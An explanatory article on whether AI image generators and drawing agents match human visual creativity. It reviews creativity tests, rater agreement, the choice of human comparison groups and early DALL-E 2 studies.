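# Whether AI image models show human-level visual creativity, and how to test it against people

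## What would it mean for an image model to be as creative as a person?

Visual creativity is the ability to produce pictures that are both original and effective. Psychologists have tested it for more than half a century, usually by giving people a meaningless shape and asking for an original drawing that includes it. In the 2020s, two kinds of AI system became able to attempt the same task. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, renders a whole picture from a written prompt. A drawing agent is a language model that also accepts images as input and draws stroke by stroke, receiving a view of the canvas between commands. Researchers have begun giving both kinds of system the psychologists' tests to see whether their pictures reach the human level.

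Two 2026 studies reached conflicting results. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Advanced Science*) found that raters scored drawings by people above pictures from Stable Diffusion. Six months later, *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) tested 14 multimodal language models as drawing agents, and eleven scored above the mean of a reference set of human drawings. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also tested different kinds of system against different people and asked their raters different questions. Comparing the results requires knowing what each team counted as creative and which people it used as the human standard.

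Most researchers call an idea or product creative if it is both original and effective, where "effective" means that it serves some purpose or makes sense to someone. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that this definition is widely accepted but has proved difficult to turn into a scoring rule. Suppose a drawing scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for effectiveness, on scales from 0 to 1. A simple average gives 0.5, which is high for a drawing that may be only a scribble. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead. With equal weights it gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and it gives zero if either score is zero.

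For a drawing, effectiveness usually means that a viewer can tell what it shows or find some meaning in it. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* that this half of the definition is hard to rate, so researchers generally ask judges only about originality. This can make a machine seem more creative than it is, since strangeness alone is easy to produce. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender asked raters separately whether each drawing was recognizable, and the agents scored lower than the people on this measure.

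"Human-level" is an even looser term. It can mean at least three things, and a model can meet one standard while failing another. The weakest standard is matching the average person, which means that the model's mean score reaches the mean of a sample of ordinary adults. Such a sample includes people who hurried or drew the first thing that came to mind, so a consistently competent model can meet this standard without making one remarkable picture. A second standard is matching artists, whose training and practice show in their work. A third is matching the best individuals, a few of whom may score far above the mean whatever their profession.

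A population's variety can only be judged across a set of pictures. A thousand people given the same starting shape will draw many different things. If a thousand runs of a model return the same dozen ideas, each picture may score well, but the set will still lack variety. Researchers call this tendency of separate outputs to repeat a few ideas homogenization.

### What language models had already done with words

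Researchers first encountered these distinctions in verbal tests of divergent thinking, which means producing many varied and unusual answers to an open-ended task. In the alternate uses task, participants propose uncommon uses for an everyday object such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, they write ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning. Software represents each word as a vector, and the score is the average cosine distance across all 45 pairs, multiplied by 100.

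By 2023 chatbots were ahead of the average person on the alternate uses task. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave 256 people thirty seconds for each of four objects and ran three chatbots through 33 sessions. Six raters, unaware that some answers came from a machine, gave the chatbots a mean of 2.91 on a five-point scale and the people 2.47. Part of that gap came from low-scoring people who gave ordinary uses or confused answers. The summary figures only partly support the paper's title. The top person's best ideas scored slightly higher than the top chatbot session's on computed semantic distance, but the chatbot session led on the raters' scores, 4.63 to 4.25.

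A thirty-second limit also severely restricts a person but not a chatbot. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) report in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* that the time people spend and the instructions they receive affect how well they perform compared with AI.

Studies using the ten-word test have had far larger samples. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models beat the human average, but the top half, quarter and tenth of the people all scored higher than any model. The comparison with these top groups is somewhat lopsided because the study selected the people by their scores but averaged all 500 responses from each model instead of selecting its best.

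*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared the top-scoring person with the top-scoring model across five verbal tasks. After filtering, the sample included 201 people and 80 models. The top person scored +0.65 on a standardized scale, and the top model scored +0.53. This margin is small and depends on the sample having more people than models.

People's word lists were clearly more varied than the models'. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and their collaborators collected ten-word lists from about 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses. Both groups averaged about 79 points, but human scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and model scores only from 70 to 85. In random draws of 1,000 words, people used 577 different words and the models used 181. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found an extreme case of repetition in GPT-4-turbo,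 which put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common human word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists.

People who work with a model may take on some of this narrowness. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that ideas people produced with generative AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations.

Average human scores on the ten-word test differ between studies. The mean was 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) and 80.86 in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 26,585 people. A model scoring 79 would therefore be above the human average in the first study but below it in the second. Zhuo and colleagues also tested 35 models, from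 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and found that larger models scored higher but that the gains shrank as size increased.

Given results like these, Rondini and colleagues reasoned that if a model's skill with language carried over to images, generative AI should outperform people there too. Two findings about whether it does carry over point in different directions.

In people, verbal and visual creativity are nearly unrelated on the best-known creativity test, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) gives a correlation of 0.06 between the test's verbal and figural (drawing) scores. Language models look more uniform. Beaty and colleagues found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance among 83 models across six kinds of verbal creativity. But they analyzed only text,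 and image generators are not language models. The expectation that a model's verbal and visual creativity go together therefore has a firmer basis for drawing agents built on language models than for Stable Diffusion.

### The picture and how it came about

All the scores above come from judging a finished answer or picture, regardless of how it was made. Creativity can also mean a process, and E. Paul Torrance, who devised the tests, defined it as the process of becoming sensitive to problems and gaps in knowledge, forming guesses about them, testing the guesses and communicating the results.

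If creativity is judged by process, an image generator may fail whatever its pictures look like. Rondini and colleagues cite critics who object that such models depend on a prompt and so lack creative agency and intention. Bianchi and colleagues assume that human and machine processes differ, and they treat consciousness and intention as irrelevant to judging the result. They also dispute the popular argument that a machine cannot be creative because it only recombines what it learned in training. People draw on stored knowledge too, and several theories of human creativity give that knowledge a central place.

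The workable way to compare pictures made by people and by models is to judge the pictures themselves, because a judge can do that without knowing who or what made each one. This product standard leaves open who deserves the credit when a person supplied the idea in the prompt.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Engineers train such a model by adding random noise to captioned images and having a neural network predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To produce a picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise, and the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in it. The program removes a little of the estimated noise and repeats the step, usually some tens of times, until a coherent image remains. The prompt steers every step toward features that fit the words. A different starting grid gives a different picture for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion does this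 on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

Experimenters adapt this machinery with three tools:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on a small, chosen set of images, so that the model picks up their style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheap by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000. Rondini and colleagues used LoRA to fit Stable Diffusion to their participants' drawings.
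- **ControlNet** is an added network that accepts a second image, such as an outline, and makes the generated picture follow it. It allows a generator to start from the same abstract shape that a person receives.
- **Inpainting** regenerates one region of an existing picture and keeps the rest, which suits a task where a given fragment must survive in the finished drawing.

### Drawing tests for people

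The figural half of the Torrance tests takes thirty minutes and has three activities. A person builds a picture around a given shape, completes ten unfinished figures, and turns a page of repeated lines or circles into as many different things as possible. Scorers count usable responses (fluency), credit added detail (elaboration), and rate the titles. Originality depends on rarity, so the manual lists common responses for each figure, and a drawing on the list scores zero for originality. In an example from Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, a student turned a figure into a flower, a common answer that earned a point for fluency but none for originality. Because common answers vary with time and place, the publishers draw up separate norms for different cultures and renew them every ten years.

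Dissatisfaction with this design led to other tests. The Test for Creative Thinking–Drawing Production (TCT-DP), which Jellen and Urban published in 1986, also asks participants to turn given fragments into a drawing, but it departed from the usual scoring for fluency, flexibility and originality. Barbot (2018), in *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation*, described two faults of the older tests. People perform very differently depending on the shape they get, and those who produce more answers have more chances to be original, so scores for quantity and originality often correlate above 0.80. Barbot's Multi-Trial Creative Ideation task (MTCI) presents a series of different shapes and asks for a single original drawing from each, at the participant's own pace. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender adapted this format for drawing agents.

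The Test of Creative Imagery Abilities (TCIA), described in *Measuring creative imagery abilities* (Jankowska and Karwowski, 2015), separates having ideas from choosing among them. A person looks at an abstract figure and lists as many things as it suggests, the more unusual the better. The person then underlines a favourite, develops it into something more original, draws it and gives it a title. The test has seven figures and no time limit. An image generator has no listing stage unless the experimenter builds one.

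Barbot gives an example of two people who received the same fragment. One made it into a mushroom and the other into "singing in the rain". If the fragment were a shallow arch, for example, the first person might have added a stalk underneath and stopped, while the second might have seen an umbrella and drawn a dancer beneath it in a downpour.

The two answers can score very differently on the TCIA, which awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three scales. The mushroom scores 0 for originality because it is a common object in its real shape, and 1 for vividness because it completes the figure simply. The dancer could score 2 for vividness if the scene is rich in detail. It might also score 2 for originality, since Jankowska and Karwowski list a surprising treatment of a cultural work among the marks of a highly original image. The third scale, transformativeness, measures how thoroughly the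 person reworked the starting figure.

### Judges, skill and agreement

Fixed criteria make scoring consistent, but they also limit in advance what counts as creative. Consensual assessment, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, avoids this by giving the judges no criteria. Several people independently rate each work from "not at all creative" to "very creative", using their own sense of the word, and their ratings are averaged. The original method uses experts in the field as judges, but many studies of drawings now use untrained raters recruited online. Bianchi and colleagues note that the result depends on who the judges are, that personal and cultural biases affect it, and that the work is slow and expensive. Because of the expense, researchers have built models that predict the ratings people would give.

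Drawing skill is the hardest thing to keep out of creativity ratings. An adult with a good idea may draw it badly, while an image generator can give almost any idea a polished rendering. If judges reward polish, the score mixes creativity with drawing skill and favors the generator.

Barbot's two test-takers show how separate having an idea is from drawing it. "Singing in the rain", the more original drawing, took 48 seconds and the mushroom took 23. But the first mark came after 10 seconds for "Singing in the rain" and after 14 for the mushroom, so the extra time was spent drawing. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told their raters to judge the idea in the drawing and disregard technical proficiency. Rondini and colleagues combined ratings of liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity into one creativity score, and execution can have a large effect on liking and aesthetics.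 The two studies therefore measured different things as creativity.

Averages mean little if the judges disagree wildly, so researchers report a measure of agreement. The most common is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Picture a table with a row for each drawing and a column for each judge. In the version that suits averaged ratings and ignores the fact that some judges are stricter than others, the formula is

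ICC = (MS_drawings − MS_residual) / MS_drawings

where MS_drawings is the variation between drawings and MS_residual is the disagreement left over once each judge's general strictness has been allowed for. A value of 1 means that the judges order and space the drawings identically. Koivisto and Grassini's six raters reached 0.88 to 0.93 on verbal answers. Drawings tend to be harder. Five trained judges scoring the TCIA for *A functional connectome phenotyping dataset including cognitive state and personality measures* reached 0.73 to 0.76.

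Split-half reliability gets at the same thing differently. Rondini and colleagues divided the ratings at random into two halves, correlated the two sets of average scores, and repeated this 5,000 times. Since each half contains only half the ratings, the correlation r understates the reliability of the full panel. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves of the panel correlate at 0.71, the full panel's reliability is 1.42 / 1.71 = 0.83, the figure Rondini and colleagues report for liking. Reliability across their five scales ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

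For k judges who agree with one another at r, the general formula for the reliability of their average rating is R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which shows why panels have to be large. In PainterBench, the agreement between single raters was only 0.25. Twelve such raters should have a reliability of 3 / 3.75 = 0.80, which matches the ICC that Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender measured for their panel of twelve. The match is approximate in principle because the 0.25 is Krippendorff's alpha, a slightly different statistic. One person's opinion of a drawing is therefore mostly noise, while the average of a dozen is fairly stable. But a stable average doesn't show that the raters are judging creativity, since raters who all prefer polished pictures will also agree with one another very well.

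### What a high score predicts

The case for taking such tests seriously rests on studies that followed children into adult life. Torrance began testing pupils at two Minneapolis elementary schools in 1958. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues report that 22 years later, the childhood scores correlated between 0.38 and 0.58 with five measures of creative achievement. After 40 years, the correlations for individual scales were 0.23 to 0.30 among 99 people, a quarter of the original group. After 50 years, *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* gives correlations of 0.20 to 0.29 with personal achievements, while IQ showed a slight negative correlation. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. That is a good deal for a childhood test to predict after half a century, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained. Torrance attributed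 the rest to motivation, skill and opportunity.

These correlations do not transfer to a model. They relate a child's score to what that child did later, after decades of motivation and opportunity, and a model has no such later life to predict. Even among people, the correlations do not extend to becoming a recognized artist. At the 50-year follow-up, the scores still correlated with personal creative achievements but not with publicly recognized ones.

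## Which people should set the human level?

The same AI-generated pictures can match one group of people's work and score well below another's. When Rondini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with ideas taken from their human participants, the pictures scored about the same as non-artists' drawings and clearly lower than artists' drawings. If the team had recruited only non-artists, it would have reported a tie for those pictures.

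Adults do not always set the highest level. In *Pencils to Pixels* (Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson, 2025), two expert raters gave drawings by seven- to nine-year-olds a higher average score than drawings by adults.

Researchers need a broad sample of the public to support a claim about ordinary people, and people who make art for a living to support a claim about artists. Few participants in the published comparisons fit either description well.

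### What artists do better

Artists are a sensible high standard if they are better than non-artists at the ability being tested. The evidence that they are better is stronger for seeing and copying than for originality.

In 2001 the psychologist Aaron Kozbelt compared art students with students of other subjects. The art students drew better copies of images and did better on visual tasks that required no drawing, such as recognizing the subject of a blurred picture (recounted in Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, 2025). Kozbelt argued that long practice in planning and making pictures had given artists specialized ways of analyzing the structure of objects.

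Eisenmann and colleagues review later experiments in which artists showed several separate advantages. Artists remember pictures better and form more usable mental descriptions of what they see. They are also better at picking out the features that matter most in a drawing and at attending to a detail without being distracted by the whole.

Artists' advantage in drawing is more likely to come from memory and selection than from raw perception. A round plate viewed at an angle casts an ellipse on the retina, but the visual system corrects for the tilt and the viewer perceives a round plate. Someone who could skip that correction would find the ellipse easier to draw, and a popular explanation is that artists can. Perdreau and Cavanagh (2013) tested this idea in *Is artists' perception more veridical?* and concluded that artists have no special access to the retinal image and no learned way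 of recovering it.

Training may not be why art students do better on visual tasks, because art schools choose their students. In *Artists as Experts in Visual Cognition* (2018), Chamberlain, Drake and colleagues gave 42 art students and 37 other students a large set of visual and drawing tasks, and the art students did better. A comparison like this cannot separate what students learned from what they could already do. PsyPost's *How artists' unique cognitive skills enhance their drawing abilities* describes a study with the same problem, which compared 40 first-year students at the Pratt Institute, a selective art school, with 41 students at a large public university. First-year students have had little time to learn from the school, so admissions probably explains much of any lead they have.

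Following the same students over time helps somewhat. In *Learning to See by Learning to Draw*, researchers tested 42 art students three times during five months of a drawing course. The students improved at drawing, at rotating shapes mentally and at finding a figure hidden in a larger pattern. But a student's improvement on one task did not predict improvement on another, as it should have if drawing practice had sharpened a single general visual ability. Repeating a test can also raise scores without any training.

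Artists' advantage seems to be limited to visual tasks. Eisenmann and colleagues cite studies in which artists' skills carried over to general visual tasks but not to logical reasoning, arithmetic or word tasks. They also cite a finding directly relevant to creativity, that artists produced more distant ideas than scientists when free-associating.

Most of this research concerns accurate copying, however, and experimenters often discouraged creativity so they could measure accuracy cleanly. Pelowski, Markey and colleagues (2019) point out in *But, How Can We Make 'Art'?* that researchers have rarely studied the making of art. When artists outscore a model on an open-ended drawing test, part of their lead may therefore come from better drawing. Eisenmann and colleagues had artists and laypeople write prompts for an image generator, so that no one had to draw. The artists still did slightly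 better at producing images unlike a given picture, so some of their advantage doesn't depend on drawing. Better ideas or a better vocabulary for describing pictures could explain it.

### Who took part

Three of the four main research teams recruited their own participants. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender instead used 300 existing drawings from a corpus that Patterson, Barbot and colleagues (2023) assembled in *AuDrA* to train a model that predicts people's creativity ratings.

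| Study | People | Task and time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rondini and colleagues | 27 artists with about 6 years of practice and 26 non-artists, both with a mean age of 25 | Drew on paper from 12 abstract shapes, with 45 seconds to imagine and up to 2 minutes to draw |
| Eisenmann and colleagues | 50 professional artists with about 22 years of practice and 49 laypeople | Wrote prompts of up to 30 words for an image generator, with 2 minutes for each |
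| Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender | 300 drawings from a corpus by adults and children | Drew on a screen from a given shape, at their own pace |
| Nath and colleagues | 148 children aged 4 to 9 and 148 adults | Drew from three shapes, the children with pencil and paper and 5 minutes per drawing, the adults on a website |

Rondini and colleagues classed people as artists if they could show a professional portfolio or proof that they were enrolled in, or had completed, a visual art degree. These artists were young, so they can represent young people with art training but not established professionals. The non-artists came from 13 countries and many fields, but they were also young, so they represent people in their twenties better than they represent the public.

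The groups were also small. The average of 26 randomly chosen people typically misses the true average of their population by about 1/√26, or 0.2 standard deviations. Having each person make twelve drawings measures that person more precisely but doesn't reduce the error from sampling so few people. A tie with this group is therefore only rough evidence of a tie with the population.

Eisenmann and colleagues had much stricter requirements for their artists, who had to be making visual art and exhibiting or selling it. The team excluded art students, along with academics who did not practice. Of the 50 artists, 47 had a master's degree or a doctorate. The team then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to find laypeople with the same combinations of education and first language as the artists.

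This matching makes it unlikely that schooling or fluency in English explains the artists' lead. It also makes the laypeople unusually educated, since most adults have no postgraduate degree. If a model outscored them, that would not establish that it would outscore the average person.

The matching covered only those two characteristics. The artists had more experience with generative AI (1.68 versus 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 3), and the team adjusted for this statistically. Most of the artists came through the contacts of a coauthor who is a professional artist and works with AI, so they may have been more comfortable with AI tools than artists in general. They also made their images by typing prompts, so the results show what artists can do with an image generator, which may be quite different from what they can do with their own materials.

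The people who made PainterBench's human reference drawings are the hardest to characterize. Patterson and colleagues told their raters that the drawings came from adults and children in different countries. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report one average for all 300 drawings, without separating the adults from the children. Scoring above that average therefore doesn't show how a model would compare with adults alone or with artists.

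They chose these drawings because their automated scorer had not trained on them. That is a good reason when testing a scorer, but it has nothing to do with who drew the pictures. Two hundred of the drawings began from abstract fragments and 100 from outlines of familiar objects, the same two-to-one mix that the agents received. But the agents' shapes were new, so people and agents never started from the same shapes. This matters because Barbot showed that people's performance varies a good deal with the shape they get. The shape made almost no difference to the agents' scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team did not run that analysis on the people's drawings.

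Nath and colleagues recruited all their children from a single Montessori school, which is a narrow basis for a claim about children. *Are children really more creative than adults?* included 92 preschoolers from nine kindergartens. Every participant handled a real tin can before listing unusual uses for one, because young children might not know the object well. Tests designed for adults often need this kind of adjustment before children's scores can be compared with adults' scores.

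The adults in *Pencils to Pixels* drew on Crealyx, Barbot's testing website. In another study on the same site, *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking*, participants drew on their own computers with a mouse or trackpad. If the adults in *Pencils to Pixels* did the same, they had a clumsier tool than the children's thick pencils, which might explain some of the older children's lead over them.

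None of the four teams describes its participants as a representative sample of adults, so the claim that a model draws more creatively than the average person is based on groups that only approximate that average.

### Pay, motivation and time

A low human average may reflect low effort as well as low ability. Eisenmann and colleagues paid €3.75 for a session of about 18 minutes (€12.50 an hour). Among the artists, 22% waived the payment, and the team reports that some cared more about taking part in an experiment than about the money. The laypeople had signed up to a site that pays people for studies. The gap between the two groups may therefore partly reflect a difference in motivation, which matching on education and language cannot remove.

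Koivisto and Grassini had the same problem with their verbal test, which paid participants £2 for about 13 minutes. Of the 310 people who opened the study, 279 finished it and 256 passed simple attention checks. Dropping the 23 who failed probably raised the human average. Even so, in 7% of the remaining human trials the person's best answer scored below 2 out of 5, which never happened with a chatbot. The researchers could not rule out poor motivation as a cause. When they repeated the comparison without the lowest-scoring people, the chatbots still led, so careless participants cannot explain the whole gap.

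Instructions also affect how hard people try. Rondini and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about creativity, so some may have settled for their first idea. This probably lowered the human scores, which makes the human lead in that study more convincing. But the team's prompt to Stable Diffusion did not ask for originality either. The instructions matched more closely in PainterBench, where both the people in the corpus and the agents had to make the most original or creative drawing they could think of.

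Time limits also hold people back more than models. Barbot reviews evidence that uncommon ideas take longer to find than common ones and that time pressure affects the quality of responses. A two-minute limit probably also holds back trained artists more than non-artists, because artists have more skill left unused when time runs out. Barbot's self-paced format avoids this, although it lets bored participants rush.

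Giving people and models equal time would not solve the problem. In PainterBench, the average time per drawing ranged from 14 seconds for one model to about six minutes for another. These times depend partly on how busy the provider's servers were, so they are a poor measure of how long a model worked on its idea.

### The average, a percentile and the best person

Once researchers have chosen a group, they still have to decide which part of it to compare with the model. Comparing averages shows whether the model's typical picture scores higher than a person's. A larger sample makes the human average more precise but does not tend to raise or lower it.

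A percentile gives the share of human pictures that score below a particular level. In PainterBench the agents' average score fell at the 83rd percentile of the 300 human drawings. It does not follow that an agent wins 83% of the time, because individual agent drawings vary around their average. The agents led by 0.88 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed normal (bell-shaped) curves with equal spread, the chance that a random agent drawing outscored a random human drawing would be

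Φ(0.88 / √2) ≈ 0.73

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The agents would win about 73% of such pairings.

Percentiles are also less precise at the top. The leading model in PainterBench, GPT-6 Astra, had an average score higher than all but one of the 300 human drawings. With so few drawings, nobody can tell whether one person in 300 or one in 10,000 would reach that level.

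Comparing a model with the best person is the least stable method, because the best score rises with the number of people sampled. Suppose people's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of n people scores below x only if all n of them do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best score, and averaging over that density gives

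E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. The result is about 2.0 for 27 people and 2.9 for 300. A model that scored 2.4 would be above the expected best of 27 people and below the expected best of 300. In both cases it would be at the 99th percentile of the population. A team with the small sample would probably report that AI had surpassed the best human, and a team with the large sample would probably report that the best humans still win.

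The number of pictures the model makes matters in the same way. Suppose its pictures average 0.5 on the human scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so they are better on average than people's and more uniform. The expected best of 27 such pictures is 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.7, which is below the expected best of 27 people. If the model makes 300 pictures, its expected best rises to about 2.2 and passes that of the 27 people. If the researchers also recruit 300 people, the expected human best rises to 2.9 and people lead again. With equal numbers on both sides, people have the higher expected best once there are about six of each, because their scores are more spread out. AI can therefore have the higher average while people have the higher maximum, and this pattern may show only that people vary more.

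Eisenmann and colleagues reported that prompts written by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did better on average than those of both human groups on the creative task, but the top images came from people. For each reference image, the model wrote ten prompts and the 99 people wrote one each, so people had about ten times as many chances to produce the top image. The expected best of 99 is 2.5 standard deviations above its group's average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten.

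In Koivisto and Grassini's data, the normal curve closely predicts the best chatbot score but overestimates the best human score. The 33 chatbot sessions had an average rating of 2.91 and a standard deviation of 0.39, which predicts a best session of about 3.72. The actual best was 3.69. The 256 people had an average of 2.47 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which predicts a best score of about 3.80, but the actual best was 3.56. The human scores had a thinner upper end than a normal curve, so the formula can guide estimates of how sample size affects the best score but can't replace real scores.

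Researchers can also change the number of attempts by discarding pictures. Nath and colleagues generated 1,350 images with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, and kept only the 450 that used the starting shape and added no color. The children also broke the rules, turning the paper upside down for about 30% of their drawings, but the team kept those drawings.

The best-rated drawing in a large set is usually a little overrated, because its raters were probably generous. PainterBench's panels had a reliability of 0.80, so about a fifth of the variation in scores was rating noise. If a drawing scored 2.9 standard deviations above the average, a new panel would be expected to place it only about 0.80 × 2.9 = 2.3 standard deviations above. The same correction applies to a model's best picture. A single drawing is also weak evidence about the person who made it, since the best drawing may come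 from someone who had one good idea and a lucky panel. Identifying the best person requires several drawings from each participant, as Rondini and colleagues collected.

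## What did the first comparisons of AI and human drawings find?

The earliest studies to compare AI output with people's work on visual creativity tasks came out in 2024 and 2025, and they disagreed about which was more creative. Most of them used DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, or GPT-4, its language model from 2023. Far stronger models have appeared since, including the drawing agents that Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tested in 2026, so the early scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The disagreements are still useful to study because they came largely from differences in how researchers prompted the model, what they measured and who judged the work.

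### Completing a shape with DALL-E 2

Nath and colleagues' *Pencils to Pixels* compared 1,338 drawings from Barbot's incomplete-drawing task, 444 by children, 444 by adults and 450 by DALL-E 2. All the drawings started from the same three shape fragments.

DALL-E 2 cannot draw stroke by stroke, so the team had it fill in the picture around the fragment by inpainting. The first prompt asked only for a creative, minimalist black-on-white line drawing without color or shading. The second also asked for an everyday object or scene, and the third for living figures. The team kept 50 valid images for each pairing of prompt and shape, one-third of what the model produced.

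Two experts scored each drawing from 0 to 4, and the team rescaled the scores to 0–1. The team also scored the drawings with two automated tools, AuDrA and OSC-Figural.

| Who made the drawings | Expert score | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Adults | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DALL-E 2, everyday object or scene | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| DALL-E 2, living figures | 0.32 | 0.61 |
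| DALL-E 2, style only | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The experts ranked every set of DALL-E 2 images below every human group's drawings, although the best set scored only 0.02 below the youngest children's. The automated scorers instead ranked every DALL-E 2 set above every human group and put the adults last.

DALL-E 2's handling of the starting shape probably lowered its scores from the experts. Children and adults almost always worked the shape smoothly into their pictures. DALL-E 2 did so only about half the time, even after the team had removed the images that ignored the shape. Only about one in six of the 1,350 images it generated both followed the rules and made good use of the shape.

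The prompts may be part of the reason. None of them mentioned the shape or asked the model to build on it, which is the point of the task for people. An inpainting model can satisfy a request for a creative line drawing by putting a finished picture next to the shape. This explanation fits where the ink went, since people put most of theirs inside the area the shape occupied and DALL-E 2 put most of its ink outside.

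### What a better prompt changed

Experts scored DALL-E 2's images higher when the prompt named a type of subject. Images from prompts that specified only a style scored about one within-group standard deviation below the adults' drawings, while images from prompts that also asked for everyday objects scored about a third of a standard deviation below. The added instruction was only a few words long and gave no specific idea, yet it closed about two thirds of the gap.

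In another study, DALL-E 2 tied with people under one prompt and clearly beat them after the prompt was changed. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz, 2024) used a task that the psychologist Thomas Ward introduced in 1994. People had up to 15 minutes to draw an animal from a planet very different from Earth, from the front and the side, and to add a name and a short description. Ward had found that people tend to borrow features from animals they know, such as matching left and right sides or familiar sense organs.

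The AI drawings came from GPT-4 working with DALL-E 2. The plain prompt gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the people. For the creativity-seeking prompt, the team first asked GPT-4 to write instructions that would make it more creative. The resulting prompt called for strange adaptations to conditions such as extreme temperatures or variable gravity, no inspiration from life on Earth, and a detailed pencil style.

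The team gathered 90 drawings from people and 90 AI drawings from each prompt. Sixty-five raters, mostly students, scored 15 drawings each on four scales from 0 to 5. Nobody told the raters that some drawings came from AI, and few noticed.

| Average rating | People | Plain prompt | Creativity-seeking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2.55 | 2.55 | 3.80 |
| Following the instructions | 3.18 | 3.07 | 4.06 |
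| Level of detail | 1.92 | 2.69 | 3.62 |
| Style and graphic quality | 2.04 | 3.03 | 3.79 |

AI drawings made with the plain prompt tied with people's on originality and on following the instructions, and scored higher on detail and graphic quality. Those made with the creativity-seeking prompt scored higher on all four. DALL-E 2's images covered about three times as much of the page as people's drawings, and drawings that covered more of the page got higher originality ratings. The drawings from the creativity-seeking prompt kept their lead when Maltese and colleagues adjusted for this.

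That lead came from an unfair comparison, because the creativity-seeking prompt included a warning against copying Earth's animals, a habit Ward had observed in people, and the human participants received no such warning. With the same advice, they might have drawn stranger animals too. In the fair comparison, which used the plain prompt, the model and the human participants tied on originality.

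Asking GPT-4 to write its own prompt did not always help. In the same study, GPT-4 also wrote stories that had to include listed words such as "towers" and "rampart". When it used its own prompt, it wrote repetitive tales of knights and princesses. After the team adjusted for length, these stories had lower originality ratings than those from the plain prompt.

DALL-E 2 trailed adults in one study and matched or beat students in the other, which used the alien-animal task. That task suited it better because it could compose the whole picture freely, without having to include a given fragment. Raters in that study also gave separate marks for detail and graphic quality, which favor an image generator over students drawing with pencils.

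### Experts and software disagreed

Careless scoring does not explain why experts and software gave opposite rankings in *Pencils to Pixels*, because the two experts agreed well with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.82) and so did the two automated scorers (0.90). Agreement between the experts' average and the software's average was only 0.48. The correlation between expert and automated scores also varied with who had made the drawings, from 0.66 for adults' drawings to 0.59 for children's and about 0.30 for DALL-E 2's. Nath and colleagues attribute this pattern to the software having been trained on adults' drawings.

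The team then used regression to find out which features of a drawing went with a high score when the other features stayed constant. Experts and software both gave higher scores to drawings that looked very different from the bare starting shape, with almost equal coefficients of 0.35 and 0.34. On other features they differed:

- **Being hard to interpret** lowered the expert score sharply, with a coefficient of −0.77. It made no difference to the software.
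- **Using the starting shape well** raised the expert score (0.16) and had no effect on the automated one.
- **The amount of ink** was the strongest influence on the automated score (0.44). It mattered much less to the experts (0.15).
- **An unusual subject** counted for somewhat more with the experts (0.14) than with the software (0.07). The team measured this by having GPT-4o caption every drawing and then checking how close each caption was to its nearest neighbors.

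The experts were therefore judging both originality and effectiveness, while the software rewarded originality of a visual kind and a full page.

Nath and colleagues interpret the split as self-bias, with human judges preferring human drawings and automated judges preferring AI drawings. Their regression suggests an explanation that doesn't require bias. DALL-E 2 often failed to use the shape, which mattered to the experts, and its drawings had more ink than children's or adults', which raised their scores from the software. The evidence about what the experts valued is weaker than the evidence about the software. There were only two experts, and one of them also scored how well each drawing used the shape, so the link between that feature and the creativity score may partly reflect one person's taste.

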